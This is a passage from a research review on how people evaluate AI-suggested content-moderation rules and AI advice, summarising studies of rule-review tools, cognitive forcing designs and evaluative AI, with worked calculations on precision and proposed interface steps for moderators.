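| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 7.8 |
| Lessons with feedback but no rules | 80.4% | 6.8 |
| Lessons with rules | 82.6% | 5.9 |
| Lessons with rules, and advice from the rules during the task | 79.9% | 7.6 |
| Advice from the rules during the task, no lessons | 81.4% | 8.7 |

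The full lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI without lessons (p = 0.042), although the paper's introduction gives the gain as 5.2%. People also became faster. None of the other conditions differed significantly from using the AI without lessons.

The rules may not explain the whole gain. People who had lessons without rules scored only 2.2 points lower than those who saw the rules, a difference that could easily be chance. The lessons without rules also used groups of images found by a different algorithm.

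The lessons made no difference in a second experiment, in which people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Accuracy was 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. People who saw the rules' advice during the task but had no lessons scored 69.8%, though the evidence that the advice did harm was weak. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people may already have known when to doubt it.

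Participants could ignore what they had learned, but they did not choose which rules to learn. The traffic-light result suggests that people can benefit from rules they didn't test if someone else has tested them on suitable data. It doesn't show whether participants would have noticed a bad rule.

### Scores and examples beside each rule

Other tools let people choose among rules and show how each one performs. *HEIDL* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool for reviewing rules that a neural network has learned. Each rule labels sentences that meet certain conditions, such as containing a verb from a particular list.

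HEIDL shows the precision, recall and F1 of every rule. Recall is the share of all relevant cases that a rule finds. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number between 0 and 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. In the earlier forum, the plain "idiot" rule has a precision of 60% and finds 600 of the 2,000 insults, so its recall is 30% and its F1 is 0.40. The delegation rule has a precision of 90% and a recall of 22.5%, so its F1 is 0.36. The plain rule has the higher F1, but it does more harm than good if a wrongful removal does three times as much harm as a correct removal does good. A moderator who sorted suggestions by F1 could therefore choose the wrong rule.

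HEIDL users can sort and filter the rules by these scores. For each rule, they also see up to four random sentences that it labelled correctly and up to four that it labelled incorrectly. These examples show what kinds of mistakes a rule makes, but users need the score to judge how often it makes them, because a rule with 90% precision and one with 60% can both come with four examples of each kind.

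A preview shows how the combined scores would change if the user added the rule to those she had already approved. This matters because rules overlap. Suppose a moderator considers a rule that matches 200 comments, 180 of them toxic, so its precision is 90%. If her other rules already remove 150 of the toxic ones, the new rule would remove only 50 further comments, 30 of them toxic, and its precision on those 50 is 60%.

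In HEIDL, users can also add or drop conditions in a rule. The tool then updates the scores and shows which sentences the rule starts or stops matching. A moderator could use the same feature to compare a rule for "idiot" with one for "you idiot" and read only the comments that match one rule but not the other.

### What four data scientists did with HEIDL

Yang and colleagues asked four IBM data scientists to find sentences about communication between the parties to a contract. The tool started with 188 rules and 28,174 sentences from IBM's own procurement contracts. Each data scientist spent about 30 minutes choosing and editing rules, and ended up with five to eight. On the IBM sentences, every set had precision and recall above 75%.

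The researchers then tested the rules on 1,259 sentences from other companies' contracts, which the data scientists had not seen.

| Rules | F1 on the new contracts |
|---|---|
| One data scientist, average | 0.32 |
| Two combined, average | 0.46 |
| Three combined, average | 0.52 |
| All four combined | 0.55 |
| Best rules by score on the IBM contracts | 0.41 |
| Neural network without readable rules | 0.44 |
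| All 188 rules with their learned weights | 0.67 |

On the IBM contracts, a person working alone did worse on average than software that picked rules by their scores. The combined rules of all four people did better than the software's choice. The full set of 188 weighted rules did better still, but people cannot easily read that many rules with different weights.

The gain from combining people's rules may come from one participant, who "subsumed the others in all combinations", according to Yang and colleagues. If this means that adding anyone else's rules to hers changed nothing, she scored 0.55 alone and the other three averaged about 0.24. The average scores for teams of two and three fit this reading, since larger teams were more likely to include her.

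The experiment had four participants and one task, so it supports only modest conclusions. Experts can reduce a long list of rules to a few in half an hour, and their choices can differ greatly in quality. No group worked without scores or examples, so the experiment can't show that these features improved anyone's choices.

Every data scientist saw scores above 75% on the screen. Those scores were correct for the IBM sentences, but the rules the data scientists chose did much worse on other companies' contracts. A moderator who sees a rule's precision on Wikipedia could be misled in the same way if she uses the rule on her own forum.

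### Trying rules on past posts

ModSandbox, a tool that Song and colleagues built after interviewing Reddit moderators, runs a rule on earlier posts from the same forum. It turns matching posts blue, highlights the words that triggered the rule, and shows a bar with the share of all posts the rule would catch. Moderators write the rules themselves, so the experiment concerns testing one's own rules rather than adopting suggested ones.

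Twenty moderators wrote rules for two tasks, using 595 posts from a forum about careers in computer science. The tasks were to find posts about getting a computer science job without a relevant degree and to find posts about COVID-19. All twenty first wrote the best rules they could in a basic system without these features. Ten then revised their rules with ModSandbox, while the other ten tried again in the basic system.

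Six of the ten moderators who used the basic system changed nothing on their second try, saying they were already satisfied. Most of those who used ModSandbox adjusted how many posts their rules caught, and usually made the rules more detailed. A second try alone evidently did little to make people test their rules.

The experiment did not establish whether the revised rules were more accurate. Two people labelled the posts to provide correct answers, but they disagreed so often that the researchers did not use their labels to score the rules. The researchers instead measured how far the moderators' rules agreed on which posts to catch, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

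| | First try | Second try |
|---|---|---|
| Job posts, basic system twice | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Job posts, then ModSandbox | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| COVID-19 posts, basic system twice | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| COVID-19 posts, then ModSandbox | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Moderators agreed more after using ModSandbox and less without it. But as Song and colleagues acknowledge, moderators can agree because they all make the same mistake. The posts that the ModSandbox group caught in the job task also became more similar to three example posts (p = 0.056). This is weak evidence of improvement, because the tool used the same similarity measure to guide the moderators' revisions.

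That measure let ModSandbox look for mistakes without labels. It treated caught posts that were unlike the examples as possible wrongful removals, and uncaught posts that resembled them as possible misses. The ranking put many of the target posts near the top in the job task but hardly helped with COVID-19. In an earlier version of the paper, Song and colleagues suggest this was because posts mentioning the pandemic covered many subjects and the language model that compared them had been trained on texts written before the pandemic. Like confidence, similarity can become unreliable when the data change.

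All ten moderators in that earlier version preferred the ranking to sorting by date or votes, but one worried that it would make him miss important posts. A ranking of likely mistakes also gives a poor estimate of precision. If a rule removes 1,000 comments and 100 of them are harmless, a perfect ranking would put those 100 first. A moderator who read the top ten would find ten mistakes and might reject a rule with 90% precision. Examples biased the other way can just as easily make a bad rule look good. Moderators therefore need a random sample to decide whether to adopt a rule, though they still need the ranking to learn how to improve it.

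### Rules and filters that language models propose

Recent tools combine language-model suggestions with tests on cases. *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for labelling texts in which users and a language model both propose rules. A rule lists words or phrases for each label and specifies how to combine them, so users can read and change it without programming. After the rules label the texts, the system selects those on which the rules disagree most or a trained model is least confident. The language model analyses these texts and suggests corrections to the labels or the rules.

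In a comparison with three other methods, including labelling by GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, users of DALL reached similar or higher accuracy in much less time. The comparison measured the whole system, so it does not show whether people judged the language model's rules well or accepted them and corrected labels afterwards.

Before building DALL, Li and colleagues demonstrated existing tools to five people and interviewed them. One participant criticised a tool that showed one text at a time alongside overall statistics about the rules, because it was hard to get a feeling for what the rules did as a whole.

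Promptimizer, Wang and colleagues' tool for personal comment filters, screens a language model's proposals more directly. Because unwanted comments are rare, the tool has the user label comments on which the language model gives inconsistent answers, rather than a random sample. When she later reports mistakes, the tool summarises what they have in common, and she can correct the summary or say which mistakes matter most. The tool then tests the language model's proposed changes on her labelled comments and offers her only the changes that perform best.

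The researchers tested a version of this tool with ten YouTube creators for three weeks. All ten built filters, and six kept using the tool or wanted to. The test shows that people will label comments and revise filters as part of their ordinary work, at least in a research project, but it doesn't show how often they would have accepted a bad change.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several proposals makes the chosen one look better than it is. Suppose the language model proposes five changes, each of which would make the filter right on 80% of comments like those the user labelled. If the tool tests the changes on 20 labelled comments and the changes' mistakes are independent, the highest score will average about 90%. Real proposals share many mistakes, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller. The tool can avoid this exaggeration by retesting the chosen change on comments it did not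 use for the choice.

### Evidence beside an explanation

These tools help only if people look at what they show. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied how often people look at evidence when it is one click away. The 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents the verdict was based on. The participants, who were judging single AI answers rather than rules, chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group saw no explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty.

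Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that the researchers cite, people followed links to outside sources 10% to 28% of the time. The comparison supports the view that effort affects whether people check sources, although the tasks differed in other ways. The researchers had also redesigned their task so that participants would concentrate on evaluating the AI.

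Written explanations made people less likely to open everything, but their decisions were about as good.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Difference between the last two rows | 37 points | 37 points | 39 points |

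The difference between right and wrong verdicts, which corresponds to the discrimination score for rules, was nearly the same in all three groups. The explanations may have told people enough to safely skip some documents, or the extra reading may not have helped. Either way, the number of documents people opened would have been a misleading measure of how well they decided.

People still relied on more than a third of the wrong verdicts, even when the evidence was shown beside them. Moderators might likewise adopt some bad rules, even when they can see ten comments that each rule matches.

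### Accepting the score instead of the rule

People might accept displayed scores as uncritically as they accepted the suggested rules. A moderator who used to adopt "idiot" because it was on a list might now adopt it because it has a score of 90%. One reason for concern is that some participants in Warren and colleagues' study found evidence more credible because it contained statistics, even though the researchers had removed the names of all sources from the documents.

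Most students in the early sessions of the *Editable XAI* study preferred rules that followed their own logic, even when the screen showed that the learned rules were more accurate.

Accepting a score can also be a good policy, depending on where the score comes from. In the earlier list of 15 words, six have 90% precision and nine have 60%, and each word removes 100 comments. Suppose somebody has labelled ten random comments per word from the moderator's own forum, and she adopts every word that was right at least nine times. Her average net benefit equals about 240 correct removals, the same as if she had run the ten-comment test herself, and she doesn't have to read any comments. If the scores instead come from an overconfident model that rates all 15 words at 90%, she adopts every word, and the harm exceeds the benefit by the equivalent of 180 correct removals.

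She therefore has to check the source of the scores, but she can do this once for the whole list. She needs to know whether the labels come from her forum, whether the people who assigned them share her standards, and whether the tool chose the rules using the same comments it scored them on. A tool could show this information next to the scores.

The tool should also not rely on the user to consider how many comments a percentage is based on, since people tend to ignore this. It could show the lower end of the confidence interval instead. A rule that was right on 9 out of 10 comments would then appear as "at least 60%", and one right on 850 out of 1,000 as "at least 83%".

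Researchers could test whether people accept scores unchecked by including some wrong scores. For example, they could show moderators a rule with a score of 90% beside ten random comments that it matches, four of them clearly harmless. If moderators adopted this rule as often as a rule whose comments supported the score, they would be trusting the score and ignoring the comments.

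## Interfaces that require a step before adoption

Even if a tool shows ten comments beside each suggested rule, a moderator can add the rule without reading them. Some designs therefore make people do something before they can see or accept a suggestion, which researchers call cognitive forcing. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

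The experiments below tested such steps on single AI answers or on suggestions about a single text. None tested them on rules that software would then apply to many cases.

### Making people wait, ask or answer first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, people had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much carbohydrate each would cut. In a quarter of the questions, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrate.

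The researchers tested three forcing designs:

- On demand: people saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- Update: people answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Wait: the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation at once, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. People in a sixth condition had no AI help. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

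| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter (p = 0.003), but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The reduction was clear only in people's choice of which ingredient to remove. For the whole answer, including the replacement, overreliance was 30% with the ordinary designs and 26% with forcing, a difference that was not significant.

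Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. When the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing, according to a rough calculation from the averages in the table. This suggests that forcing made people reject some good advice along with the bad.

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but their trust and their wish to use the system were not significantly lower. The main evidence for the trade-off is a correlation in which people who trusted or liked a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. That could also happen if some people trust AI more and follow it under any design. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so we can't tell from this experiment which works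 best.

The researchers also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct choices about which ingredient to remove from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. Only the first group improved significantly on the whole answer. The researchers conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already enjoy effortful thinking, but they tested each group separately, and the two groups' gains on the ingredient to remove were similar. The first group also trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

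Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment on psychiatric judgements of violence risk with 373 participants. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people who enjoy thinking less than others do.

The same paper summarises 2025 work on partial explanations, which show only part of the AI's solution. People relied on wrong answers less with a partial explanation than with none, and a complete solution reduced that reliance further. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that people catch more mistakes when checking takes less effort. A step that withholds information can make people think, but can also hide what they need to find the mistake.

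### Asking for a written reason

A randomized experiment from September 2026, *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec), comes closer to rule adoption because participants chose which of several suggestions to put into effect. Students in a data science course at a US university wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, suggested eight revisions.

The researchers had the model produce four sound suggestions and four flawed ones. Each flawed suggestion had a different problem: a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, a recommendation to use irrelevant data, a misinterpretation of possible results, or the wrong structure for a proposal. A note warned everyone that AI content can include mistakes.

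One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each of eight suggestions and wrote a brief reason for each decision. Another 65 did the same without giving reasons. The remaining 66 first chose whether to accept all, none or some of the suggestions, much as people can in commercial writing tools. Five students did not finish. The table compares the first two groups.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
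|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Difference | 16 points | 45 points |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students who had to write reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions than students who did not, and about as many sound ones. They were better at telling the two kinds apart and only slightly stricter. In signal detection theory, the group averages give a *d′* of about 0.5 without reasons and 1.3 with them, and a threshold *c* of −0.6 without reasons and −0.4 with them.

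Extra clicks alone seem to have had no effect. In the batch group, 32% accepted all the suggestions at once, about the same as the 31% who accepted them all one at a time. The batch group can't show how reasons affect sound and flawed suggestions separately, because a software error stopped students who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion.

Tao and colleagues compare times only within each group. Among students who rejected at least one suggestion, the median time was about three minutes longer for those who wrote reasons, or 22 seconds more per suggestion. Students who wrote reasons accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion on average, so avoiding each one took roughly three extra minutes. This estimate is rough because the students excluded for accepting every suggestion may differ between the two groups.

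The reasons students gave were often poor. Of the students who rejected the false theory, only 14 questioned whether it was true. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, which is the kind of plausibility judgement the third view describes. Students who accepted flawed suggestions mostly wrote vague approval such as "worth adding".

The experiment can't separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of spending longer on the decision. Being asked for reasons may also have made students suspect that something was wrong, although they would then probably have rejected sound suggestions more often too. Half of the suggestions were flawed, a far higher share than students would normally see, so the benefit per minute would usually be smaller.

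### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed a different approach, called evaluative AI, in 2023. The system presents competing hypotheses with evidence for and against each (Yin, Miller and colleagues, *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, 2026), without giving a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a medical case study, contrasts this with systems that "recommend and defend", and notes that people may prefer a recommendation because it takes less effort to use.

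Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the approach with 302 people, who judged whether a house's price was low, medium or high. The software calculated how strongly each attribute *x* of the house, such as its age, supported each price *h*:

$$\text{weight of evidence}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive number is evidence for the price, and a negative number is evidence against it. If 60% of expensive houses and 20% of other houses have a fireplace, a fireplace is evidence for a high price, with a weight of log 3, or about 1.1.

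One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it, a second saw only that evidence, and the third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence on all three prices but no prediction. Everyone judged 12 houses, and the model was wrong about six of them. People gave each price a probability. The researchers rated these probabilities using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and what was true, so lower scores are better.

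| | Prediction with evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes spent | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The evaluative group had a significantly better Brier score than either of the other groups and took no longer. People who saw the evidence for a prediction but not the prediction itself often ignored the evidence, apparently because they couldn't tell which price it supported. The evidence could also mislead people. For one expensive house, it favoured a medium price, and every participant chose medium.

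### Why a second test found no gain

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. In his experiment, 375 people in Germany saw 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated the chance that each earned more than the median income, with a possible bonus of up to £6. People in the evaluative group had to click one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

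| Group | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only, shown at once | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI, evidence behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The Brier scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.154). People in the evaluative group took longer than people with no AI or with only a recommendation. Of its 91 members, 57 (63%) opened the evidence in every round, usually clicking on both sides within a few seconds. Kornowicz calls this superficial engagement, although the share is almost the same as in Warren and colleagues' study, where 64% opened every document.

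The accuracy of the two models may explain much of the disagreement. Compared with people who saw predictions, Le and colleagues' evaluative group followed wrong predictions about 21 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about 7 points more often. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, and everyone who rejects a wrong prediction then finds the right answer, the change in accuracy is

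$$21\,(1-a) - 7a \ \text{ percentage points}$$

This is a gain of 7 points when the model is right half the time, as in Le and colleagues' experiment, but no gain when it is right 75% of the time, as in Kornowicz's (15 of 20 cases). Evaluative AI might therefore have changed people's behaviour in the same way in both experiments but improved accuracy in only one.

Le and colleagues also displayed the evidence differently, showing it at once, so their evaluative group is more like Kornowicz's evidence-only group than his evaluative group. The evidence-only group scored slightly better than the group given both recommendations and evidence, a difference in the same direction as in Le and colleagues' experiment. Kornowicz's task also had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and people could often guess the recommendation by comparing the evidence on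 each side.

Random variation may also have hidden a small benefit. Each person made only four estimates, and the difference between two groups' Brier scores had a standard error of about 0.02, nearly as large as the gain Le and colleagues found.

A third experiment suggests that evaluative AI can change which mistakes people make without changing how many. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was similar with and without recommendations, but people who received recommendations accepted themes on weaker evidence than people without AI. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation used roughly the same threshold as people without AI. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. The shift in threshold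 was no smaller among participants who knew more about the task.

If suggestions led a moderator to adopt rules on weaker evidence, she could make as many correct decisions as before, but more of her mistakes would be adopting bad rules rather than rejecting good ones. Her rules would then remove more of her members' harmless comments.

### Steps for someone adopting a rule

These results suggest several steps that a moderation tool could require. This part is all inference, because nobody in these experiments adopted rules of this kind.

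The tool could ask the moderator to write some of her own rules before it shows its list, as in the update design. This would limit priming, because she would have thought of "moron" before she saw "idiot". But it wouldn't help her judge whether the suggested rules work.

The tool could ask a moderator for a written reason before she adopts a rule. The students in Tao and colleagues' study had their own drafts in front of them, so they could compare each suggestion with the text it would change, but a moderator could write "removes insults" without opening a single comment. It would be better to ask her for a comment that the rule would wrongly remove, because she would have to read comments to find one.

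The tool could also show the rule's mistakes just above the "add" button. If somebody has labelled 30 random matching comments, a rule with 90% precision will have about three mistakes among them, and one with 60% precision about 12. The moderator would need to see all of them with the total. This takes little of her time, but the tool can't do it without labels.

If no labels are available, the tool could keep the "add" button inactive until the moderator has read ten random matching comments and marked each one "remove" or "keep". It would then allow the rule only if she had marked at least nine "remove". The next table compares this procedure with adopting all 15 suggestions unread. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of policies, with ten seconds to read each comment.

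| | 6 good rules out of 15 | 12 good rules out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad rules avoided | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| Good rules lost | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Change in net benefit, in correct removals | +420 | −18 |
| Added minutes, reading all ten comments | 25 | 25 |
| Added minutes, stopping at the second mistake | 16 | 21 |

On the worse list, the step takes about three minutes for each bad rule avoided. The tool can reduce this to about two minutes, without changing which rules pass, by ending the test at the second "keep", when the rule can no longer reach nine out of ten. If each correct removal saves the moderator five seconds of deleting by hand, the improvement saves her 35 minutes, more than the reading takes.

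On the better list, the step wastes her time and slightly lowers the net benefit. The gain also depends on what she would have done without the step. If she already reads three comments per rule and requires all three to be right, reading seven more for each word on the worse list takes 17.5 minutes and avoids only 1.5 more bad rules, or more than 11 minutes per bad rule avoided.

The tool could therefore require the reading only where it is likely to help. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using forcing in the small share of cases where it should improve the decision most. A moderation tool can count the comments each rule matches, so it could require a test for a word that removes 1,000 comments but not for one that removes 20. If the two rules are equally likely to be bad, testing the first is worth 50 times as much and takes the same time.

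### When the step becomes a routine click

People can complete a required step without thinking. Ten of the 64 students who had to write reasons still accepted all eight suggestions. Their justifications were typically short, and some students repeated the same one. Other students correctly rejected every flawed suggestion but wrote "Not really necessary" each time, which doesn't show that they had found the flaws.

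Habit could make this worse over time, but these experiments were too short to test this. A moderator might use the same tool for years, while Buçinca and colleagues' participants answered 12 scored questions with each design and Tao and colleagues' students did a single class exercise. Kornowicz's participants took longer to open the evidence in the first of their four rounds than in later ones, though they may just have learned where the buttons were.

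Checking a rule without reading the comments could be worse than not checking it at all. Suppose a moderator marks every comment "remove" without reading it, at one second each. All 15 rules pass in two and a half minutes, including the nine bad ones on the worse list. The tool then records each rule as right ten times out of ten, and another moderator who sees that record may decide that she doesn't need to test the rules herself.

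To prevent this, the tool could mix in two comments that she had judged harmless on an earlier day, leaving them out of the rule's score. If she marked both "remove", the tool would ask her to start again. She might occasionally fail this check by changing her mind about a borderline comment, so the tool should choose comments that were clearly harmless. The check adds 20 seconds per rule, or five minutes for a list of 15. A timer wouldn't prevent the problem, since she could look away until it ran out.
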